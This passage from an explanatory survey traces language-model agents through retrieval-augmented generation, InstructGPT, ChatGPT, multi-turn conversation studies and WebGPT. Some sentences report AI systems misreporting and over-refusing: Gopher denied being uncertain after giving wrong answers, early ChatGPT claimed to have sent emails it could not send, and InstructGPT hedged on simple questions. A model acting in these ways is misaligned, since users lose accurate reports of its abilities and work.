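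These scores may not carry over to human customers, because *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people. The tasks are also fairly self-contained, with a policy that fits in the model's input. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) added a banking test in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 interlinked documents before it changes an account. The agents they tested had trouble finding the right documents and applying complicated policies correctly. Qwen3.8 Max has the highest score for the banking test on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page, at 51.3%.

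## Answering from retrieved passages: RAG

SimpleTOD's outer program could search for trains because the database had separate columns for the destination and the day. Most knowledge is in ordinary prose, which has no such columns. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, finds passages that seem relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and its name.

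### Facts stored in weights

BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, can complete "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom" with "pound". It learned this in pre-training, and the fact is spread across its weights. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is hard to tell which facts a network has stored, or where. If the UK changed its currency, an engineer could not simply look up the old fact and edit it, and would have to train the model further. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) adds that such knowledge is hard to trace, so a user who doubts the answer has no source to check.

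Storing more facts also takes a larger network. Google's T5 model correctly answered 27.0% of the questions in the Natural Questions benchmark with 223 million parameters, and 34.5% with 11 billion, about fifty times as many. If the facts are in a collection of documents instead, an editor can correct a fact by changing a sentence, and a user can read the passage an answer is based on.

### Finding the passages

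Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. They searched these passages with the Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), which Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues had introduced in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020). DPR uses two BERT networks. One turns each passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers, once and in advance. The other turns the question into a vector of the same length when it arrives. The program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. This sum, called the inner product, is the passage's relevance score.

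If x is the question, z a passage, and q(x) and d(z) their vectors, the retrieval probability is

p_η(z | x) = exp(d(z) · q(x)) / Σ_z′ exp(d(z′) · q(x))

where η stands for the retriever's weights. RAG keeps only the K passages with the highest scores, typically between 5 and 50. An index of the vectors lets the program find them without comparing the question with all 21 million.

The two networks have to learn which texts belong together. Karpukhin and colleagues trained them on questions paired with passages that contained the answers, minimising

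−log [exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻))]

Here s⁺ is the inner product with the right passage and each s⁻ is the inner product with a wrong one. Most of the wrong passages were the right passages for other questions in the same batch. The researchers also added passages that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer, so the networks could not succeed by matching words alone.

One example in the DPR paper pairs a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* with a passage that mentions "the villain Sauron". A keyword search would have trouble matching the two, but DPR can give them similar vectors. On Natural Questions, DPR's top 20 passages included one with the answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25, a standard keyword method. BM25 did better on SQuAD, 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because people wrote those questions while looking at the passage and reused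 its words.

### Writing the answer

The program joins the question to each retrieved passage and gives the result to BART, a model with about 400 million parameters. Unlike GPT models, BART has an encoder, which reads the whole input in both directions, as well as a decoder, which writes the answer one token at a time. Researchers pre-trained it to restore text they had deliberately corrupted.

Different passages may suggest different answers, and Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. For an answer y made up of the tokens y₁ to y_N, RAG-Sequence computes the probability of the whole answer under each passage and then takes a weighted average:

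p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p_η(z | x) × Π_i p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

RAG-Token takes the average separately at each token:

p(y | x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p_η(z | x) × p_θ(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In both formulas, θ stands for BART's weights. Suppose someone asks who wrote *On the Origin of Species*, and RAG retrieves two passages. The first, about the book, has an inner product of 2, and the second, about the geologist Charles Lyell, has an inner product of 1. Since exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, their retrieval probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. All the numbers in this example are invented.

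| Passage | Retrieval probability | "Charles" as first token | "Darwin" after "Charles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the book | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| About Lyell | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The probability of "Charles Darwin" is then

RAG-Sequence: 0.73 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 0.618

RAG-Token: (0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.5) × (0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2) ≈ 0.563

RAG-Token gives the right answer a lower probability here because the Lyell passage keeps its full weight of 0.27 at the second token, where it makes "Lyell" likely. But RAG-Token can combine facts from several passages. When Lewis and colleagues had it write a quiz clue for "Hemingway", it drew on one passage for the title *The Sun Also Rises* and on another for *A Farewell to Arms*. The passages mattered mainly for the first token of each title, because BART could complete the titles from its own parameters.

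Lewis and colleagues trained BART and the question network together on pairs of questions and answers, without labels for the right passage. The answer itself provides the signal. Guu and colleagues had shown for a similar system that training changes each passage's relevance score in proportion to

[p(y | z, x) / p(y | x) − 1] × p(z | x)

A passage's score rises if the passage makes the correct answer more likely than the average over all passages does. With RAG-Sequence and the numbers above, this comes to +0.23 for the passage about the book and −0.23 for the one about Lyell. Lewis and colleagues left the passage network unchanged because updating it would have meant recomputing the 21 million vectors.

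### Results with and without retrieval

The scores below are the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| System | Retrieval | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters | No | 34.5% | 50.1% | 37.4% |
| The same, with extra training on names and dates | No | 36.6% | 60.5% | 44.7% |
| RAG-Token | Yes | 44.1% | 66.1% | 45.5% |
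| RAG-Sequence | Yes | 44.5% | 68.0% | 45.2% |

RAG had 626 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as the T5 models in the table. It clearly beat them on the first two sets of questions, but was less than a point ahead of the better T5 model on WebQuestions. The parameter count excludes the index, which took about 100 gigabytes of memory before compression. RAG also started with a retriever already trained on labelled passages for Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

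RAG's accuracy depended heavily on good retrieval. When Lewis and colleagues replaced the dense retriever with BM25, RAG-Sequence's score on the Natural Questions development set fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, RAG still answered 11.8% of Natural Questions correctly.

To test whether they could update the system without training, the researchers built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands by December 2018 and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With the 2016 index, RAG named the 2016 leader 70% of the time and the 2018 leader 4% of the time. With the original 2018 index, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time and the 2016 leader 12%. Swapping the index changed most of the answers without changing the model's weights.

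### REALM and RETRO

REALM, which Guu and colleagues at Google published three months before RAG, added retrieval to pre-training. The model learned to fill in missing names and dates using retrieved passages. In one example, the missing word was "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a Fermat prime. BERT gave "Fermat" a probability of about 1 in 100 trillion. REALM retrieved a passage about another Fermat prime and gave the word a probability of 12.9%.

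If the retriever returns useless passages at the start of this training, the model learns to ignore them, and the retriever then gets no signal to improve. Guu and colleagues therefore first trained the retriever to match sentences with the documents they came from. Because they also kept updating the passage network, they had to rebuild the index about every 500 steps. When they rebuilt it far less often, accuracy on a Natural Questions development set fell from 38.2% to 28.7%.

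REALM reached 40.4% on the Natural Questions test, below RAG but well above the 33.3% of an earlier system that lacked this pre-training. When Guu and colleagues replaced its copy of Wikipedia with a newer one, REALM could name Jennifer Lawrence as the founder of a production company whose page was new. But facts in the weights can still override the documents. With both copies, REALM completed a sentence about the prime minister of the United Kingdom with "Thatcher", three decades after Margaret Thatcher left office.

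*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's RETRO, which used a database of 1.75 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the size of Wikipedia. RETRO divides its text into chunks of 64 tokens. After each chunk, it retrieves similar chunks from the database, along with the text that followed them, and uses these to predict the next chunk. With 7.5 billion parameters, it performed comparably to GPT-3 on the Pile, a varied collection of text, although GPT-3 was more than 20 times larger. Some of RETRO's gains came from copying, because parts of the test texts also appeared in the database.

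After fine-tuning, RETRO correctly answered 45.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, compared with 30.4% for a similar model without retrieval. RETRO scored only one point higher than RAG, which was a twelfth of its size. But RETRO was given Wikipedia passages selected by DPR for this test, so the result doesn't measure the value of its larger database.

### Hallucination in conversation

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested whether retrieval makes a chatbot more truthful. They fine-tuned BART on conversations about Wikipedia topics, with and without retrieval. People then rated 100 replies from each system on topics absent from training. FiD-RAG, in the last two rows, uses a retriever trained with RAG but lets BART's decoder attend to all the passages at once.

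| System | Passages retrieved | Replies with some false content | Engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART alone | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The raters were researchers at the lab that ran the study. 100 replies are too few to distinguish 7.9% from 9.6%, but the difference between BART alone and every retrieval system is very large. Retrieving more passages seems to have increased the errors, perhaps because the model mixed up facts from different passages. The replies with retrieval were also somewhat less engaging.

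In one conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval wrongly wrote that Henry was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token gave the correct year, 1977, and described Henry as a French coach and former player. FiD-RAG added that Henry was the current manager of Monaco. This was true when the copy of Wikipedia it searched was made, but outdated by the time the researchers checked the reply.

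### Long answers that ignore the passages

A system can retrieve a good passage and then not use it. In early story-writing experiments, Lewis and colleagues saw the retriever "collapse" and return the same documents for every input, and BART learned to ignore them.

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that wrote paragraph-length answers to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It topped the public leaderboard. When they replaced its retrieved passages with random paragraphs from Wikipedia, its score for word overlap with human answers barely changed, from 24.42 to 24.20. Human judges didn't consistently prefer either version. With one setting, 40% preferred the answers written from retrieved passages and 33% preferred those written from random ones. With another, 31% preferred the answers from retrieved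 passages and 37% preferred those from random ones.

Krishna and colleagues offer two main explanations. At least 81% of the validation questions appeared in the training set in different words, so the model could often answer from memory. The human answers it learned from also shared little text with the retrieved passages, so training did not reward relying on them. The overlap score was a poor measure of answer quality, because repeating the question five times scored higher than RAG did.

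This result may not apply to short factual answers, which often appear word for word in the passage. The index swap shows that RAG did use its documents for such questions. But displaying a relevant passage next to a long answer does not prove that the answer came from it. Krishna and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely repeat their tests with random passages.

### One search, with the question as posed

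Suppose a user asks where the singer of a little-known band went to school. The singer's name is in the band's article, and the school is in the singer's own article. A person would read the first article and then follow a link or search for the name. RAG can't do either, because it searches only once, using a vector of the original question. If the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, BART still generates one.

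RETRO searches after every 64 tokens, always using the chunk it has just processed as the query. Shuster and colleagues tried a version of RAG that drafted a reply, searched again using the draft, and then wrote a final reply. The second search could depend on the first, but the number of searches was still fixed. In both systems, as with SimpleTOD's database query, the designers had decided in advance when to search. WebGPT, covered in a later section, instead learned to operate a search engine step by step.

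### Fixed retrieval and agent-led search in 2026

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish pipelines from agents by who controls the process. The designer of a pipeline fixes its steps, including any loops, whereas the model in an agent chooses while it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often.

The advantage can be large. At Microsoft, *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gave models tools for searching a collection, finding words within a document, opening a document at a chosen line, and summarising their findings when the context window filled up. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings that average 140 pages, traditional RAG answered 24.2% correctly. GPT-5-mini with the new tools reached 92.0%, close to the 94.0% it scored when given the right pages. Another agent, limited to keyword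 search tools, answered only 32.7% correctly, so agents need good tools as well as control over the search.

On BRIGHT, a set of difficult questions from online forums, Suresh and colleagues measured roughly how often the right web page came first in the results. A single search scored 8.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the tools scored 49.6%. This comparison exaggerates the agent's benefit because Microsoft's search engine trades some accuracy for speed; the best specialised retriever scored 27.8% with one search. The agent used 2.6 times as many tokens as a single search on BRIGHT and 7.8 times as many on FinanceBench.

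Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, which compared an agent with a fixed pipeline that could rewrite the question and use a second model to re-rank the passages. The agent was better at rewriting questions, scoring 55.6 for the quality of its search results against the pipeline's 52.8. On the two datasets where the pipeline also re-ranked the passages, the pipeline scored 49.5 and the agent 43.9. The agent could search again when the results were poor, but did so only 10% of the time, and about half of the documents it then found were the same as before. The agent cost up to 3.6 times as much as the pipeline.

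Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent could only search or answer, and each question had one to three relevant documents on average, so it had little to explore, whereas the agent at Microsoft could look around inside very long documents. Agent-led search is probably worthwhile when one result is needed to find the next or when the answer is deep in a long file, while a good fixed pipeline may be better value for simple questions.

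Agents also make poor decisions about when to stop. *AutoSearch* (2026) describes one that found the answer with its first search and immediately ran a second to "verify" it. Some strong models have the opposite problem with fixed retrieval. In *MC-Search* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro often declined to answer questions involving text and images when it had only one retrieved item. Retrievers may need to change too. According to *Agentic-R* (2026), retrievers trained for one-shot RAG don't consistently beat general-purpose ones when an agent writes the queries, possibly because they were trained on questions people had asked.

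*T-Search* (2026) combines the two approaches. A fairly small model searches in several rounds, up to a limit, and returns a ranked list of passages with a one-line reason for each. Any other model can then write the answer. The retriever and generator are still separate, as in RAG, but the retriever is now an agent.

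## From text completion to conversation: InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The systems described so far learned the format of their task from fine-tuning, whether that was a game command, a booking record or a short answer. A base model, which has only been pre-trained, may not treat a question as something to answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responds with four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That would be a likely continuation on a web page of writing exercises. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making models do what people intend, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing the task a user wants.

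A base model may also write both sides of a dialogue. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 wrote a new question about socks and answered it, then wrote and answered another. This could be a serious problem in an agent, because a model that keeps writing after a command may make up the command's result.

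### An assistant in the prompt

The easiest remedy was to write the start of a conversation and let the model continue it. DeepMind tried this with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Given only "What am I thinking?", Gopher produced a diary entry, something like a blog post, or a string of further questions. DeepMind then added a prompt that described Gopher's role and began a polite exchange between Gopher and a fictional user. Gopher now stayed on topic through a series of questions about cell biology and ended with a correct link to a Wikipedia article.

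The prompt did not make the answers reliable. In another conversation, Gopher named the wrong winner of the 2021 US Open and said that e^(iπ) + 1 is 2, when it is 0. When the user asked whether it was uncertain about any of its answers so far, it replied "No." The model could also depart from its instructions. Under hostile questioning, it once began a reply by saying that it was ignoring the request to avoid political, social and religious issues. Fine-tuning Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of dialogue from the web didn't improve its conversation. In 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned version half the time.

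*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from Anthropic, used a longer prompt containing 14 invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The model ended its reply by writing the label for the human's next turn, which signaled the outer program to stop. Askell and colleagues left unprompted models out of their human comparisons because they were very unlikely to follow the format.

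The prompt worked better with larger models. On two tests of writing Python code, it lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It was also expensive. At 4,600 words, or roughly 6,000 tokens, it filled about three quarters of the 8,192-token context window. The researchers therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as if the prompt were present, by minimising

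L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities without the prompt are from the original's probabilities with it. This "context distillation" freed the space the prompt had taken up in the context window. Raters preferred the model with the full prompt only slightly more often, about 53% of the time.

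Both versions still made up facts. Askell and colleagues also worried that a prompt might only teach a model to sound like an honest assistant. Their example was a model that implies it can book a flight, the same fault as SimpleTOD's invented bookings.

### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two replies is better even when they would struggle to write a good one. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used such judgments to train the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, because they had found that people gave inconsistent scores. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to produce text that the reward model scored highly.

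Five thousand comparisons were enough to change the model's style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. Training worked less well for summaries, where 60,000 comparisons produced what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news.

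Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries free of unsupported statements, compared with 6 of 30 before training. But they had wanted summaries in the model's own words and had not told labellers to penalise copying. They suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked more closely with their labellers, answering questions in a shared chat room and checking how often the labellers agreed with them. They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the gain came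 from longer summaries, but controlling for length reduced the preference by only about five points.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of training too hard for a high reward. The summaries improved at first but got worse with further training, and eventually people liked a summary less when the reward model scored it higher. A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, so a policy can find unusual outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. To limit this, both teams added a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

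### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the method from summaries to almost any written request. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and took most of the prompts from customers testing early versions of the model. The labellers had to write the first prompts themselves because customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions.

| Stage | Training prompts | What labellers provided | What the stage produced |
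|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About 13,000 | A written reply | A fine-tuned GPT-3 |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | A ranking of 4 to 9 replies | A 6-billion-parameter model that scores replies |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | Nothing | InstructGPT |

The first stage is behaviour cloning, with a whole reply as the action. In the second stage, every ranking gives a set of pairs, so nine ranked replies give 36. Let x be the prompt, y_w the reply the labeller preferred and y_l the other one. The reward model gives each a score r_θ, and training minimises the average over all pairs of

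−log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Take the request about the moon landing, with invented scores. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a simple explanation and 0.5 to a list of further requests. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the explanation with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller does, the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the labeller prefers the list, the loss is −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training moves the two scores almost three times as strongly, in the opposite direction.

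In the third stage, the model from the first stage writes replies to new prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the weights to maximise

E[r_θ(x, y) − β log(π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ E[log π_φ(x)]

The policy π_φ is the model being trained, and π_SFT is the fixed model from the first stage. The first average is over prompts and the policy's replies, and the second is over ordinary pre-training text. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_SFT. The last term, weighted by γ, maintains the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

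To continue the example, suppose β is 0.1 and the policy produces a flattering, long-winded reply with a reward of 2.0. If the policy is now 1,000 times as likely to write this reply as the starting model was, the penalty is 0.1 × log 1,000 ≈ 0.69, which leaves 1.31. If the simple explanation's probability hasn't changed, it has no penalty, and its score of 1.5 is now the higher of the two.

InstructGPT learned by reinforcement, as CALM's agent had, but each attempt consisted of one prompt and one reply, so the model never had to choose an action that would be rewarded only several steps later.

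### What the raters preferred, and what still went wrong

Labellers preferred replies from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The two fine-tuning stages for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

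The test prompts came mostly from people using InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. But the results were similar on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and new labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. A more lasting problem is that the labellers had to guess what customers wanted, because they were judging requests other people had written. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

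InstructGPT also hallucinated less. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the input, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT still accepted false premises. When asked about eating socks after meditating, it replied that there were "many theories", including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. It also hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it listed several unpredictable factors before giving the likely result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers had rewarded cautious answers too much. The model did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It usually followed harmful instructions, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when both were asked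 for toxic text.

Preference training also lowered the model's scores on some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding the pre-training term made all of these declines smaller. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which tests the ability to choose a sensible continuation of a text, but still scored below it on translation and two reading tests.

### ChatGPT

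In Patel's interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, traced it to WebGPT. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web (covered in the next section). People often have follow-up questions, and the model sometimes needs to ask what they meant, so Schulman's team decided to make the next version conversational. That version could also browse, but the team de-emphasized browsing because the new base model already had so much knowledge.

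That model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series and had finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 finished training that August, and its early instruction-following versions impressed many at OpenAI, who lost interest in the chat project for a while. Schulman's team carried on and eventually combined the chat data with the instruction data.

OpenAI's launch post (2022) describes how ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI also converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them as replies to the conversation so far.

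When a user sends a message, the outer program gives the model that message and the earlier ones, each labelled by speaker. The model writes one message and a marker that ends its turn, and generation stops until the user replies. SimpleTOD had used similar markers, but with a fixed set of segments designed for bookings, whereas a chat message can be about anything.

Schulman thought the chat format helped the labellers as much as the model. "Complete this text in a helpful way" is a vague task, but most people have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave. As a result, he told Patel, the model had a more coherent personality and a better sense of its limits. OpenAI's post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's responses to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT replied that he died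 in 1506 and then described an imagined visit.

ChatGPT was a fairly small technical step from InstructGPT. Schulman said that another instruction-following model, released shortly before, would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat interface, although it was less factually accurate and worse at recognizing its limits. According to a report quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week after its launch on November 30, 2022. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

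ChatGPT still had several of InstructGPT's faults. OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers. When a request was ambiguous, the model usually guessed what the user meant instead of asking.

### What agents gained, and what they still lacked

Models that followed instructions made agents much easier to set up. A developer could describe the available commands and the required format in a paragraph instead of fine-tuning a model on transcripts, as with CALM and SimpleTOD. In Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation, labellers found that InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. But it had trouble with several constraints at once, which suggests that a long list of rules would have been risky.

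The conversational format also suits the loop of action and observation, because the outer program can return each command's result as the next message. The user's goal stays in the model's input as long as the whole exchange fits in the context window.

ChatGPT could not take actions such as sending an email, but Schulman recalled that early versions would claim to have sent one. The team added around 30 examples in which the assistant explained that it lacked such abilities, and the model then stopped claiming many other abilities that the examples didn't mention.

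ChatGPT also launched without web browsing, so it could learn about recent events only if the user described them. It had no memory between sessions. These limits did not come from preference training. OpenAI had already applied that method to browsing in WebGPT, and DeepMind had combined it with search in Sparrow, a chatbot discussed below with LaMDA.

### Long conversations in 2025 and 2026

Later models can take in far more text, but they may still lose track of a request that arrives in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving math problems, and split each request into short messages. One problem concerns Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight:

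1. How long before Jay is ready?
2. It's a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The answer is five hours, since eight of the 20 snowballs melt each hour, leaving 12. A model that responds after the fourth message will probably output three hours, and must then revise its answer when it receives the message about the melting.

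The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, using another language model as the user. Average performance fell from 90% when the whole request came in one message to 65% when it was split across messages. The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, which is more than these two averages imply. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. The setup favored the models, because they could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

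Laban and colleagues ran each task many times to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. The models' best results fell only slightly, but the gap between their best and worst results grew much larger. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a full solution too early, and keep relying on it after new information contradicted it. The simulated user was simpler than a real one and always provided all the necessary facts eventually, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse.

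*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested the effect of a model's earlier replies by deleting them from its input and keeping only the user's messages. Performance on the math problems partly recovered. When the replies were left in, a detail the model had invented early on could carry through to the final answer, and in one case flawed reasoning led a model to conclude that the problem was impossible. An agent can't delete its earlier messages as freely, because they include the commands it has already run.

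Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models are capable enough but misread the user's intent. They added a "mediator" that uses past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as one explicit instruction, which substantially reduced the drop in performance for a range of models. Like deleting the old replies, this gives the model something closer to a single complete request. But the mediator can't supply a fact the user hasn't mentioned yet, so the model still has to recognise when to ask.

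Models can do well over many turns when they can find missing information. In the customer-service tests described earlier, a simulated customer also reveals the problem gradually, yet Claude Fable 5 passed most of the tasks. Some of the difference is because it is newer than the models Laban and colleagues tested, but it could also look up an order in the database instead of guessing.

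## Browsing the web to answer questions: WebGPT

RAG searched once, using the user's exact question. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from OpenAI, wrote its own search queries, opened the results and chose when to stop browsing. It then wrote a paragraph-length answer with numbered references. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used Microsoft's Bing for the search itself and concentrated on training the model to use it. Hilton's post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* describes the project as an early attempt to build language models that are useful for many tasks and rarely make careless false statements.

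### One command at a time

At each step, the outer program gives the model a written summary of where it stands. In one example from Nakano and colleagues, the user wants to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts. After four commands, the summary contains:

- the question;
- one saved quote, from a website about birds, which states that crows and their relatives are the only animals known to give gifts to humans;
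- the past actions: a search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a click on the bird website, a quote, and a step back;
- the text of the current page, which is the list of search results again, with a number for each link;
- the number of actions left, 96.

The model responds with one command.

| Command | What the outer program does |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and shows the results |
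| Click, with a link number | Opens the page |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the passage as a reference, if it is on the page |
| Scroll up or down, top, back | Moves within the page or returns to the previous one |
| End: answer | Stops the browsing and asks for the answer |
| End: nonsense or controversial | Stops without an answer |

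The outer program ignores anything else the model writes, but still counts it as an action.

Each step starts with a fresh context containing only the updated summary, so the model keeps a fact from an earlier page only if it has quoted it. This stops a long search from overflowing the context window, but it makes the choice of quotes very important.

The outer program also strips pages down to text and replaces images with their descriptions. It removes links to Reddit and Quora, and blocks any page that shares ten consecutive words with the question or the reference answer, because the model might otherwise copy an existing answer.

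### From quotes to a cited answer

Browsing ends when the model gives an "end" command, runs out of actions, or reaches the maximum total length of quotes. The outer program then passes the model the question and the numbered quotes, and the model writes its answer from them.

Nakano and colleagues illustrate this stage with a randomly chosen test question about why people decided that certain words were "bad". WebGPT had saved five quotes: three from a Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. According to the second quote, there is no single answer because every word has a different history. WebGPT's answer makes the same point in nearly the same words and cites quote 2. It then lists some categories of bad words and connects swearing with strong emotions, citing quote 3 for both. The answer cites only these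 two quotes, both from the radio page, although the reader sees references to all three websites.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 could already read a page and summarise it, but it couldn't write commands in the format the browser required. CALM's developers had faced the same problem with GPT-2. Nakano and colleagues therefore built a graphical version of the browser, paid contractors to answer questions with it, and recorded their commands.

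They collected 6,209 of these demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each, and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, which took about ten minutes each. In total, this was roughly 5,100 hours of work. Five of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", the Reddit forum that Krishna and colleagues had used.

To compare two answers, a contractor rated how trustworthy the references were, marked which claims they supported, and then chose the better answer overall. Contractors only had to decide whether each claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, which is quicker and less subjective than researching the facts themselves. Even so, two contractors agreed only 73% of the time.

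The researchers used the data in several ways, with a separate set of questions for each stage of training:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to reproduce the demonstrators' commands and answers (behaviour cloning).
2. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons, with the same kind of loss as InstructGPT's. It scores an answer together with its references.
3. They used the reward model either for reinforcement learning or for best-of-n sampling, in which the cloned model answers the question n times and the program keeps the answer with the highest score.

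Reinforcement learning was harder here than for InstructGPT, because WebGPT could give up to 100 browsing commands before its answer earned any reward. Nakano and colleagues had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes after each attempt, which roughly halved the number of attempts it needed.

### Better than the demonstrators

The best WebGPT model had 175 billion parameters and answered each question with the best of 64 attempts. The table shows how often people preferred each model's answers, with ties counting as half.

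| Model | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 | The human demonstrators | 56% |
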